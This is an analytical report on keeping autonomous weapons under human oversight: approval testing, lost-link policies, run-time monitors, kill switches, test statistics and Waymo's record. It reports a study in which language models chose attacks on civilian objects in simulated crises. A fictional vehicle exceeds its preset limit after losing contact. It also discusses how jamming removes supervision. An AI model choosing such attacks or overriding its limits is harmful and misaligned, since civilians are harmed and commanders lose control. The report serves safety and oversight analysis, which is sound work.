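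Approval is a formality when the person would have said yes to whatever the machine proposed. This is likely when the person has too little time, sees only the evidence the software has selected, or expects trouble for refusing.

A person who wrongly approves an attack may still have made a real decision based on several sources of information. In 2009, Ramos authorised his platoon to open fire after snipers, machine gunners and intercepted radio messages all wrongly pointed to enemy fighters. The platoon fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

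The share of proposals that an operator approves is a poor measure of how carefully they check them. If 98 of every 100 targets that the software proposes are correct, a perfect operator approves 98 and one who isn't looking approves 100. A log of decision times is more useful. If a proper check takes 45 seconds, an operator who approved 240 targets in an hour must have approved at least 160 without a proper check.

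The most direct test is to mix in false targets for which the examiners know the right answer. Airport security does something similar by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of luggage. A simple score is then:

value of approval = share of correct targets approved − share of false targets approved

Someone who approves everything scores zero, and so does someone who decides by tossing a coin. The table shows two hypothetical operators who each see 1,000 proposals, 20 of which are wrong.

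| | Careful operator | Inattentive operator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct targets approved | 97 percent | 99 percent |
| False targets approved | 20 percent | 95 percent |
| Value of approval | 77 points | 4 points |
| Wrong attacks that go ahead | 4 | 19 |
| Correct targets refused | About 29 | About 10 |

The careful operator prevents 16 of the 20 wrong attacks but also turns down 19 more correct targets than the inattentive one. A commander has to decide whether preventing those wrong attacks justifies rejecting the extra correct targets, which depends on how bad a wrong attack would be.

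A force could repeat the test with 10, 20 and 30 drones, and again when all of them need an operator's help at once. It could then define fan-out as the largest number of drones at which the score stays above an agreed minimum. Programmes such as the Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator would be more informative if they published such a score along with the number of vehicles per operator.

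The test is limited because operators may learn to recognise the false targets. Adding false targets to a live mission could also cause an attack if the software failed to block it, so exercises are safer. The test also needs many cases to be precise. If an operator rejects 16 of 20 false targets, the true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 percent.

### Control or command?

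Many diplomats and campaigners have argued that autonomous weapons must remain under "meaningful human control". The phrase has no agreed definition, but most versions require thorough testing, clear accountability, and trained operators who understand the weapon and have the time and means to intervene.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue for replacing this idea. They see little sense in building autonomous machines and then requiring that someone be able to intervene at every moment, because this slows the machines down and relies on radio links that an enemy can jam. They would treat a machine more like a junior officer under "mission command". The commander would set the goal, the acceptable risk and the limits, and the machine would decide how to reach the goal. The force would first have to test and certify the machine for that kind of mission.

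In a fictional example of the idea, a ground vehicle carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The vehicle proposes three routes, and the commander chooses one partly hidden by trees and tells it to report any detour that would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a 7 percent detour. The vehicle tries to report this but can't get a message through, so it takes the detour, and the commander approves it afterwards.

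That is probably the right behaviour for an ambulance, but it would be alarming in a weapon, because the vehicle exceeded its limit when nobody could stop it. A drone that searched beyond its approved area because it had lost contact might find civilians whom the commander had deliberately excluded. Limits on attacks therefore need to be firmer than limits on journey time.

Hepworth and colleagues write that it may not always be possible to predict what the machine will do, so they would shape its decisions with constraints and preferences. This conflicts with the ICRC's position that the user of a weapon should be sure in advance that every possible strike would be lawful. Command could meet that standard with tight enough constraints, but the machine would then have much less room for the initiative that makes the proposal attractive.

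Supporters of command reasonably reply that a supervisor with a 20-minute queue has no meaningful control either, and that pretending otherwise may be more dangerous than admitting the drones are unsupervised and limiting them accordingly. The two sides are also closer than they sound, since Hepworth and colleagues accept that meaningful control doesn't require anyone to steer. The main disagreement is over whether a person must be able to step in during the mission.

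The two approaches can cover different tasks on the same machine. One person could use broad orders to move 100 drones around, as the OFFSET commander did, while a larger team approves each attack. The number of attacks would then depend on the size of that team, but commanders could still add scouts, decoys and supply vehicles without adding as many people. No team can approve attacks beyond radio range, so safety there depends on how the drones behave when they lose contact.

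## What a system does when it fails or loses contact

A drone may lose contact because an enemy jams its radio, a hill blocks the signal or its antenna fails. Nobody can then give it new orders, so it relies on instructions its designers and commander chose in advance. Scharre groups these instructions into three policies, which differ in how much force the drone may use on its own.

### One jammed drone under three policies

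Suppose a drone with four missiles is flying to destroy two radars that an operator approved as targets before take-off, and jamming cuts its link to the operator on the way. A missile launcher then locks on to the drone. Later, under some trees, the drone's cameras pick up what looks like another launcher, which nobody has approved as a target.

Under a fail-safe policy, the drone may attack only the two approved radars. It can jam the launcher that threatens it or try to dodge, but it can't shoot back, and it flies past the vehicle under the trees. Today's cruise missiles work much the same way. The force may lose the drone, but the drone won't attack anything a person didn't approve. It could still kill someone who arrived at a radar after the operator approved the attack.

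A fail-dangerous policy also lets the drone defend itself with limited, proportionate force, so it may fire at a launcher that locks on to it. That could save an expensive aircraft, but the software has to identify the attacker correctly. When a Patriot radar locked on to a friendly F-16 in 2003, the pilot destroyed the radar, and a drone with this permission might well do the same. During a crisis, an enemy could deliberately provoke the drone into firing.

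Under a fail-deadly policy, the drone may also attack the vehicle under the trees, and anything else its software classifies as a target, until it runs out of missiles. This gives the force its best chance against mobile launchers. It also turns the drone into a fully autonomous weapon the moment the link fails, even if a person had been approving every shot until then.

| Policy | Launcher that locks on | Vehicle under the trees | Attacks without approval |
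|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Jams or evades | Ignores | None |
| Fail-dangerous | May fire back | Ignores | Up to 4, only against apparent attackers |
| Fail-deadly | May fire back | May attack | Up to 4, against anything it takes for a target |

Scharre sees some value in letting drones defend themselves but doubts that armies need them to attack new targets on their own. He also accepts that a fail-deadly system can sometimes be safer for a force's own people. A ship's missile defence is a plausible example, because if it stopped firing when the operator's console failed, the next missile could kill the crew.

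### Jamming as an off switch

An enemy who knows that drones are fail-safe can protect mobile launchers by jamming the area around them. The drones can still attack the approved radars without a link, but nobody can approve new targets. An army that mainly hunts mobile targets would lose most of the benefit of its drones, and the enemy would only need to buy a jammer.

Fail-deadly drones keep attacking when they lose contact, which gives the enemy a different advantage. By jamming the link, the enemy can remove human supervision at a time and place it chooses, such as over a field of decoys or a road full of refugees. A commander who chooses this policy therefore needs operating limits tight enough for an unsupervised weapon, even if the plan is to supervise it throughout.

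Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that a weapon should lose permissions as the evidence behind them gets worse, whether because of a lost link, unreliable satellite navigation or smoke. Oktenli answers the objection that this rewards jamming by saying that leaving a weapon with full authority "converts uncertainty into permission". A drone that is no longer allowed to attack can still navigate, watch, follow a target, relay data or return to an agreed area. A drone might keep permission to attack certain kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agree.

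This reduces what the enemy gains from jamming, but the launcher under the trees still survives. Scharre suggests keeping a person within communications range instead. Jam-resistant radios have limited range and carry little data, but a still image of a launcher doesn't need much. Uncrewed aircraft could therefore fly ahead while someone in a nearby crewed vehicle approves their targets. This puts that person closer to the fighting, which drones were partly meant to avoid.

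### When the signal comes back

A link may return for a few seconds and then drop again. If a drone regains full permission at the first good signal, its permission to attack could switch on and off repeatedly, and an enemy could control the switching with short bursts of jamming. Oktenli's rule is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately". The drone would lose a permission at once but regain it only after the signal had stayed good for some time, another sensor had confirmed it, or an operator had given approval again.

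Household thermostats use a similar method. They turn the heating on at, say, 19 degrees and off at 21, because with a single threshold of 20 the heating would keep switching on and off.

Oktenli would also tie each permission to the evidence that justified it. If an operator approves an attack on a truck and the drone loses sight of it behind smoke, the approval should not carry over to whichever truck comes out.

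Slow recovery creates a weakness that Oktenli only partly addresses. Suppose a drone needs ten seconds of clean signal before it may attack again. An enemy who jams for one second in every ten leaves only nine clean seconds at a time, so the drone never recovers. The enemy gets the full effect of continuous jamming while transmitting only a tenth of the time, and Oktenli notes that intermittent jamming is harder to locate. A shorter wait would help the drone resume attacks but would make false recoveries easier. Oktenli reasonably declines to propose one waiting time for every weapon, since a ship under missile attack can't wait as long as a drone near a village.

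### How a run-time monitor works

Losing contact is only one kind of failure. A drone with a perfect link can still fly into a hill because its control software has made a mistake, and modern control software is often too complex for anyone to test in every situation. Engineers can instead add a run-time monitor, a separate and much simpler component that overrides the complex software when a safety limit is near. It works in a loop, many times a second:

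1. The complex controller proposes a command, such as a steeper dive.
2. The monitor predicts where that command would put the aircraft a moment later.
3. It checks whether a simple backup manoeuvre could still avoid the ground from there.
4. If so, the command goes through. If not, the backup takes over until the aircraft is clear.

Engineers have to verify the monitor and the backup thoroughly, but they no longer have to prove that the complex controller will never command a fatal dive.

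The check in step 3 has to look ahead, because an aircraft can be well above the ground and already beyond saving. The height it needs is roughly:

height = v × sin θ × t + r × (1 − cos θ)

In this formula, v is the aircraft's speed, θ the dive angle, t the delay before the pull-up starts and r the radius of the pull-up curve. For a 5 g pull-up, r is about v² ÷ 4g, because one g only offsets gravity. At 200 metres per second in a 30-degree dive, an aircraft needs about 240 metres of height, losing 100 during a one-second delay and another 137 while pulling up. At 300 metres per second it needs about 460 metres. A monitor that enforced one fixed minimum height would therefore act too late for fast aircraft or too early for slow ones.

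### Aircraft that pull up by themselves

The best-proven monitor of this kind is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force has used on F-16s since 2014. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system predicts a crash from the aircraft's position, its performance and a digital map of the terrain. At the last moment it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. In the F-16 the "complex controller" is a human pilot, who may be distracted, disoriented or unconscious. One student pilot in Arizona passed out during a hard turn, and the system had already begun to recover the aircraft when the student woke up and pulled harder.

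The system needs to wait until the last moment to take the controls because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. If it kept taking over during normal flying, it would be a hazard, and pilots would probably use the override.

According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths happen when a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground, and Auto GCAS, which pulls the aircraft up automatically, can prevent 98 percent of these crashes. If both figures hold, the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths. In tests that ended in 2010, the U.S. Air Force recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure. That is a strong record, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 560.

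The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said in December 2026 that Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) ("Israeli F-16s to get American ground-collision avoidance system"). Lockheed Martin's account lists the same totals alongside installation plans for 2019 and 2020, so the count may be several years old and too low.

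Counting saves also takes judgment, because someone has to decide whether the pilot would have crashed without help. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents with the F-22, which has a different version of the system. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, but Lockheed Martin is sure of only one. Manufacturers rarely claim less than their customers do, so Lockheed Martin's caution makes its F-16 figure more believable.

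Israel is buying the system for its F-16s at a cost of tens of millions of dollars, and the US Navy plans to install it on two types of carrier aircraft, as Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports.

AI software can fly the X-62A, a modified F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. If the software takes the aircraft outside preset limits, a separate system disconnects the software and returns control to the pilots on board. DARPA reported in 2024 that AI programs had flown the X-62A on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, including dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights, even though engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. A separate safety layer makes rapid software changes less dangerous. But the last backup was a pilot on board,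 so the tests are weak evidence about uncrewed aircraft.

### Why a monitor can't check a target

A monitor needs something to measure, a clear limit and a safe alternative. Flight provides the first two, because height, speed and distance can be measured and "stay above the ground" is a clear limit.

No sensor can directly measure whether a person is a combatant or is trying to surrender. A monitor for this would need recognition software about as complex as the software it was checking, so nobody could verify it in the same way. The two programs would probably also make some of the same mistakes, as separately written programs often do.

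Simple monitors can still enforce the parts of a target decision that depend only on a map, a clock or a counter. They can block an attack outside the approved area, after the permitted time or within 300 metres of a listed hospital. C-RAM's no-fire sectors around friendly aircraft work this way. But these monitors need accurate data. If the map wrongly labels a girls' school as a military facility, as outdated data reportedly did in Iran, the monitor won't block the attack.

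A cruder option is to block any shot when a heat sensor detects a person near the target. The sensor wouldn't need to tell soldiers from civilians. This option might suit a weapon that attacks unattended radars, but it would rule out most attacks on vehicles, which have people in them. An enemy could also protect a radar by posting someone beside it, and the sensor might miss a civilian indoors.

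Pulling an aircraft out of a dive takes skill and enough height, but a weapon can usually just hold its fire when a target's identity is uncertain. This safeguard depends on detecting the uncertainty, and recognition software can report high confidence in a wrong answer. Scharre cites an experiment in which neural networks identified patterns resembling television static as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 percent confidence. A monitor that checked only the confidence score would have approved all of those answers.

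### Stop commands and the drone-boat accidents

If no monitor catches a machine's error, a person may still be able to stop the machine. The stop command has to reach the engine or the weapon, and it may have no effect if it travels through the software that has failed.

Two US Navy accidents in the summer of 2025 involved broken connections of this sort. David Jeans of Reuters reported that in one, during a July test off California, an autonomous boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another boat hit its side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Rival companies Saronic and BlackSea had built the boats. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the stalled boat as adrift and the other as approaching at high speed.

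A few weeks earlier, another BlackSea vessel suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain went into the water. Rescuers picked up the captain, who declined medical attention.

An unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment, so the exact sequence of events is not public. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied the autonomy software for some of the boats. The pause doesn't prove that L3Harris's software was at fault, and the company says it stands behind the product's safety.

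Fairly simple protections might have prevented both accidents. A monitor could have slowed the moving boat when something appeared in its path, since a simple rule can check the distance to an obstacle. A switch that physically disconnected the engine during towing would have worked whatever the software was doing.

A stop command also fails if the link is down. Designers can instead have the controller send a regular signal, perhaps once a second, and make the machine stop when the signal ceases. At that rate, a boat travelling at 35 knots that stops its engine after three missed signals covers about 54 metres before it begins to slow. This method does not depend on anyone noticing the lost link, but it also lets a jammer stop the boat, just as a jammer can disable a fail-safe drone.

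Physical access to the machine is a more dependable backup. Scharre points out that today's supervised defensive weapons sit on crewed ships, bases and vehicles, where they are wired to their operators and someone can physically disable them. With a remote weapon, people can intervene only through software, and an enemy who broke into that software could cause wrong attacks and block the stop command at the same time. Physical access has limits too, because nobody can reach a drone 200 kilometres away to disable it, and the towing accident showed that standing close to a faulty machine is dangerous.

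A weapon that ignores commands can hinder its own side even if it never fires, because troops have to keep away from it. Scharre compares it to a mad guard dog. A few such drones circling over a valley could close the valley to friendly troops.

### When stopping is dangerous

Switching a machine off may not be enough to make it safe, although that is often the fallback that "fail-safe" implies. At Three Mile Island the reactor shut itself down within seconds, but the core stayed hot and still needed cooling, and a third of the water escaped through an automatic relief valve that had stuck open.

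Handing control to a person can also fail. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected as designed. The aircraft was flying normally, and the pilots recognised the sensor problem within 11 seconds. They then misread what the aircraft was doing, put it into a stall and crashed, killing all 228 people on board. A remote operator with dozens of drones may also lack the time and practice needed to take over.

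When a self-driving car develops a fault, braking to a halt is reasonable on a quiet street but dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway, where it is better to slow down and pull onto the shoulder. Gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared from 100 kilometres an hour takes 14 seconds and nearly 200 metres. The steering, brakes and some sensors must therefore keep working after the main computer fails, so that a backup system can drive the car for a short time. A stopping place that is safe for one car may also be unsafe for a fleet, as happened when stopped cars blocked streets in San Francisco.

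An aircraft cannot pull over and stop as a car can. Many small civilian drones respond to a lost link by flying back to their launch point, which works well if they have enough battery and a correct position. This is riskier for armed drones, because one that has just malfunctioned brings its warhead back to its own crew. A 2018 presentation for NDIA, an American defence industry association, lists "unsafe returns to base" among the standard hazards of military uncrewed systems, alongside loss of contact and loss of control over weapons. It also lists fail-safe autonomy among the areas that had no meaningful safety guidance or policy.

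A force can avoid the return flight by making the weapon destroy or disarm itself, as the ICRC wants when nobody can supervise the weapon effectively. Self-destruction removes the warhead but scatters fragments, so it is safer over the sea than over a town. Disarming the weapon avoids the explosion but leaves explosives for somebody to find.

Either mechanism can fail, so designers need more than one. The 1996 rules on landmines require this of anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. At least 90 percent must destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup, such as a battery that runs flat, must disable enough of the rest that no more than one in a thousand of all the mines still works after 120 days. A drone's battery runs down in hours, so the drone soon stops searching for targets, but its warhead may stay dangerous for years unless a separate mechanism makes it safe.

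## Testing before use and widening use step by step

To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one in a thousand of its mines still work after 120 days, a manufacturer would have to test about 3,000 mines and find that every one had gone dead. If each trial has a chance p of failing, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. A tester who sees no failures can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

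Enlarging a force without adding risk requires many more trials. Suppose a force accepts one failure per 1,000 engagements, which takes 3,000 clean trials (trials without a failure) to establish. If it then carries out ten times as many engagements and wants the same total risk, the failure rate has to fall to 1 in 10,000, and showing that takes 30,000 clean trials. Any failure during the test raises the number of trials needed.

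| Failures during the test | Trials needed for 1 in 1,000 | Trials needed for 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 63,000 |

A weapon also has to be much better than the standard to be likely to pass. One that fails on average once in 3,000 trials has only a 37 percent chance of passing a test that requires 3,000 trials without a failure. Its developer will be tempted to make a small change and try again, but repeated attempts weaken the test. A weapon that fails on average once in 1,000 trials has a 5 percent chance of passing one such test, but a 40 percent chance of passing at least one of ten. Someone other than the developer should therefore count the attempts.

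The trials must also be independent. Flying 200 drones across the same field on the same afternoon tests their separate sensors 200 times, but it is closer to a single test of the software they share. The shared flaw in the earlier 200-drone model appeared in one mission in 2,000. Ruling out a flaw that common would take 6,000 missions by the whole fleet, in varied conditions, without a failure.

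### When old trials stop counting

The 3/n limit holds only for conditions like those in the trials. Suppose a drone completes 3,000 trials over open desert without a failure, and the army then flies a tenth of its missions over towns, where the drone fails on one mission in 50. The overall failure rate could be as high as 2.9 per 1,000 missions, nearly three times the limit of 1 per 1,000 from the trials, and at least two-thirds of the failures would happen over towns.

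Strictly speaking, a new version of the software has not been through any trials. Developers usually rerun the old tests to check that nothing has got worse, which is sensible, but those tests can't reveal failures in situations they don't cover. This is a particular problem for recognition software that learns from examples, because retraining it to recognise one object may change how it classifies others.

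An enemy can make error rates from earlier tests meaningless. An object that fools the software might appear in one random trial in 1,000, but an enemy who discovers it could place it beside every target. More random trials would not help, but testers who deliberately try to fool the drone might find the weakness before the enemy does.

Simulation can run a million trials overnight, but only of situations its programmers thought to include. The F-22s whose computers failed when they crossed the international date line would probably have passed every simulated flight that didn't cross it.

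### Are accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that no amount of care can prevent every serious accident in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, applies his argument to weapons. The parts of a complex system affect one another in ways that operators can't see, and tight coupling means that trouble in one part spreads to the next before anyone can step in. Small faults will sometimes combine to cause an accident nobody predicted. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system works, not from unusual carelessness. At Three Mile Island, operators disbelieved some of their instruments because the readings didn't fit their idea of how the plant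 could behave.

Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations" argue that some groups, such as aircraft carrier crews and air traffic control centres, run dangerous technology with very few accidents. These groups train constantly, expect things to go wrong, learn from small errors and let the people on the spot respond to surprises.

High-reliability researchers think backups can make a reliable system out of unreliable parts, but Perrow's followers think each backup adds connections that can hide a fault, and encourages people to take more risks. They also doubt that organisations learn well from accidents, because people deny responsibility and file misleading reports.

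Neither theory predicts an accident rate, which makes both hard to disprove. An "inevitable" accident might happen every year or once a century, and an organisation with an excellent record may not have had a disaster yet.

Perrow's theory implies that a force that wants many weapons should plan for accidents. It could loosen the coupling by making drones pause between attacks or keeping fewer armed drones in the air at once. It should also do without any weapon whose worst accident it could not accept. High-reliability research is more encouraging, since it suggests that a force can field many weapons if it grows no faster than it can train crews and correct mistakes. Ukraine's army gives its soldiers a day of training or less on automatic functions, so it is not yet that kind of organisation.

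UNIDIR doubts that good crews would be enough, because autonomous weapons operate largely out of their crews' sight. Safety also competes with other aims. For example, a commander planning a surprise attack may prefer radio silence to a link that would let someone monitor the weapon and shut it down. Perrow's advice therefore seems the better guide for fully autonomous weapons, which lack the alert people who keep a carrier deck safe.

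### How the Pentagon tests weapons

Every munition the US services might use in joint operations needs a safety review, according to Hall (2017) in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*. The organisation that wants the weapon first weighs its risks against its benefits. The review then covers safe storage, handling, transport and use. The initial safety work should be complete before full engineering development begins. An early review can stop a bad idea before it becomes expensive, but there is no finished weapon to test yet. Hall acknowledges that operators find it increasingly difficult to predict how an autonomous weapon would perform against an enemy who adapts.

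U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires tests of whether an autonomous weapon works "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Any change after the initial operational tests requires new testing to confirm that the critical safety features still work. If an update creates a new operating state, testers may have to examine that state separately. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for more tests. Before fielding the weapon, the service must show that it can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

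These requirements cover changes in the place, the enemy and the software, but they don't set a numerical threshold. The directive requires "sufficient confidence", which testers in one programme might claim after 30 trials and testers in another after 30,000.

In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, a study for the Office of Naval Research, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) tried to make general principles testable. They collected 565 questions about risk from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons, and sorted them into 13 groups. A buyer can reword each question as a contract requirement. In an invented example, "Does the weapon stop attacking when it leaves its approved area?" becomes "The weapon shall stop attacking when it leaves its approved area", which a tester can check. Commanders could also use the questions as a checklist before a mission.

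One of the 13 groups covers whether the tests represent the full range of conditions the weapon will meet. The list makes it harder to forget a question, but the buyer still has to decide how many trials are enough to answer each one. A commander in a hurry would need a much shorter version.

### Cuts to the test office

The directive gives much of this work to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office sets standards for testing autonomous weapons and approves the test plans of major programmes. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals such as M16 rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The testing office reports to the defense secretary and Congress, not to the services that want the weapons, so it is well placed to count a developer's failed attempts.

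In May 2025 Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. He said it had redundant functions not required by law and expected the cuts to save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Albon (2025) reported in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* that, according to sources, the cuts were partly a response to the office's plan to oversee tests of Golden Dome, a proposed American missile shield.

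The office's civilian posts fell from 126, of which 20 were vacant, to 30. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the office oversaw 265 programmes in 2024 and 173 in 2025. Part of that fall is harmless, because some programmes had ended or merged. Even so, the number of programmes per post rose from about two to almost six. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 45 posts in January 2026, a slight recovery.

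The remaining staff told GAO that they had to take on more programmes, work outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to central test data for about two months. Breaking Defense reports a shortage of expertise in electronic warfare, which is serious because jamming is a main reason for making weapons autonomous.

New weapons often bypass the office. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports that in February 2026 the office oversaw just 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route to the field, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of them. The directive's testing rules apply to every autonomous weapon, including those on the fast track, but most fast-track programmes don't get the office's independent check. Staff told GAO that the services might use the fast track to avoid some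 tests.

Staff have an interest in a larger office, so their warnings are not conclusive. The cuts may also have done damage that has yet to appear, since test reports don't include flaws nobody looked for. Outsiders now have less information because the office has removed all its public reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). The watchdog group POGO has archived copies.

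Congress has since required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations on testing policy, including involving testers earlier, and the Pentagon fully agreed with seven. It had not carried out any of them by August 2026, according to the Office of Senator Warren.

### Testing language models on the laws of war

Software that only advises commanders needs testing too, because its suggestions can lead to attacks. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in three regions with the language models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. The models chose military actions for rival nations over several turns. Drinkall counted attacks on civilian objects, which the laws of war forbid, and on objects with both civilian and military uses. Drinkall also scored each attack for the civilian casualties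 it might cause.

All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The average casualty score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a test that asked each model only one question would have missed the worst behaviour.

Newer models have replaced all three, and Drinkall tested general-purpose versions not adapted for military use, so the results are poor evidence about what an army would use today. The method is more useful because testers can repeat it with every new model, but they would need many more simulations. If Drinkall divided the simulations equally, each model had 30. A model that attacked no civilian objects in 30 simulations could still attack them in nearly 10 percent of a much larger set.

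### Waymo's expansion

Waymo has the largest civilian record of widening use step by step. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, then began limited service in Austin in 2024. Its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 357,000 rides a week in California alone by September 2026. The company says its software goes through a formal safety review before it drives on public roads.

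By the end of June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 percent |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 percent |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 percent |

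Waymo's cars have continued to have fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers as the fleet has grown. Waymo (2026) reported 92 percent fewer after 170 million miles, and the company has since reported 94 percent fewer after 220 million. The latest figure is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate could be nearly three times as high, but that would still be about 85 percent below the human rate.

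Waymo counts the crashes it has to report to federal regulators, whoever was at fault. For human drivers, it uses police reports, leaves out freeways and adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes because people fail to report about a third of them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be 74 percent, rather than 82.

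An independent study supports the main finding. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Compared with human drivers, Waymo had 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes, which is very close to the company's own figure. The result varied by city, from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

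IIHS also criticises the federal reporting system for requiring companies to report crashes but not miles. Only Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, so outsiders cannot calculate its competitors' crash rates.

Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates have also criticised Waymo's data as incomplete. According to Hubbard, nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, which makes the injury figures look better because an empty car has no one inside to injure. The effect is probably small, because airbag deployments depend less on who is in the car and show the same 82 percent reduction.

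Empty cars matter more if the aim is to carry people safely. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile driven would mean 64 percent fewer per mile with a passenger.

The record is still too short to judge the death rate well. American roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, 271 million miles without a death would show only, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million.

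Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet there grew, even though the rate per mile fell and most crashes were minor, according to Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* ("Waymo's robotaxi crashes tripled in Los Angeles").

Waymo's two recalls in 2026 over closed freeway lanes show why a new setting needs its own evidence. Millions of safe miles on city streets were little help in predicting how the cars would handle freeway construction zones. Waymo could leave the freeways and keep its city service running. A company that had opened everywhere at once, without a record for each setting, would have found it harder to decide what to withdraw.

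### What carries over to war

A force can use the 3/n rule to choose the size of its next step. If it has flown n missions without a failure and plans M more of the same kind, it can expect at most about 3 × M ÷ n failures on average, at 95 percent confidence. After 3,000 missions without a failure, that limit is about 0.3 failures for another 300 missions and three for another 3,000.

Starting with few drones also limits the damage from a shared flaw. With 20 drones instead of 200, the flaw in the earlier model would cause 80 wrong attacks instead of 800. But the flaw appears only once in 2,000 missions, so the force would have a 14 percent chance of discovering it in the first 300.

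Like Waymo, an army could add one new condition at a time. It might begin with radars on the open sea, then move to radars on land, and then to vehicles. It could also run its targeting software without letting it fire, and compare the software's choices with those of human operators. An operator who checks 80 proposals an hour would get through 3,000 in less than 38 hours. Operators make mistakes too, especially if they trust the software too much, so someone would need to check a sample of their answers against better evidence.

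The comparison with robotaxis is weakest when it comes to the enemy, who looks for whatever the software handles worst and then repeats it. Drivers and road crews aren't trying to make a robotaxi fail, and a junction that was safe one day is usually safe the next.

Armies also get less feedback than Waymo, whose cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week by March 2026 and which learns of nearly every crash. An army has almost no real engagements to learn from in peacetime, and although it has many in wartime, it may never find out who was in a vehicle it destroyed.

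Expanding slowly also gives the enemy time to study captured drones and prepare decoys before the full force arrives. Commanders therefore have a reason to expand quickly at the stage when caution would be safer. A record from the first thousand missions may be out of date by the second thousand, as the maker of Ukraine's FP-1 found when Russian air defences adjusted.

Exercises in which a separate team tries to fool the weapon can reveal some weaknesses before the enemy finds them. During a war, a sudden change in the results is a useful warning. If operators normally reject 2 percent of the software's proposals and begin rejecting 6 percent, the enemy may have found a new decoy that fools the software. Drones that had been attacking without approval should then require it again until testers know the cause.

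## When opposing autonomous forces meet

A force can test its drones against its own decoys and pilots, but usually not against an enemy's drones, because it doesn't have the enemy's software. Two sets of drones that passed all their tests may therefore behave dangerously the first time they meet.

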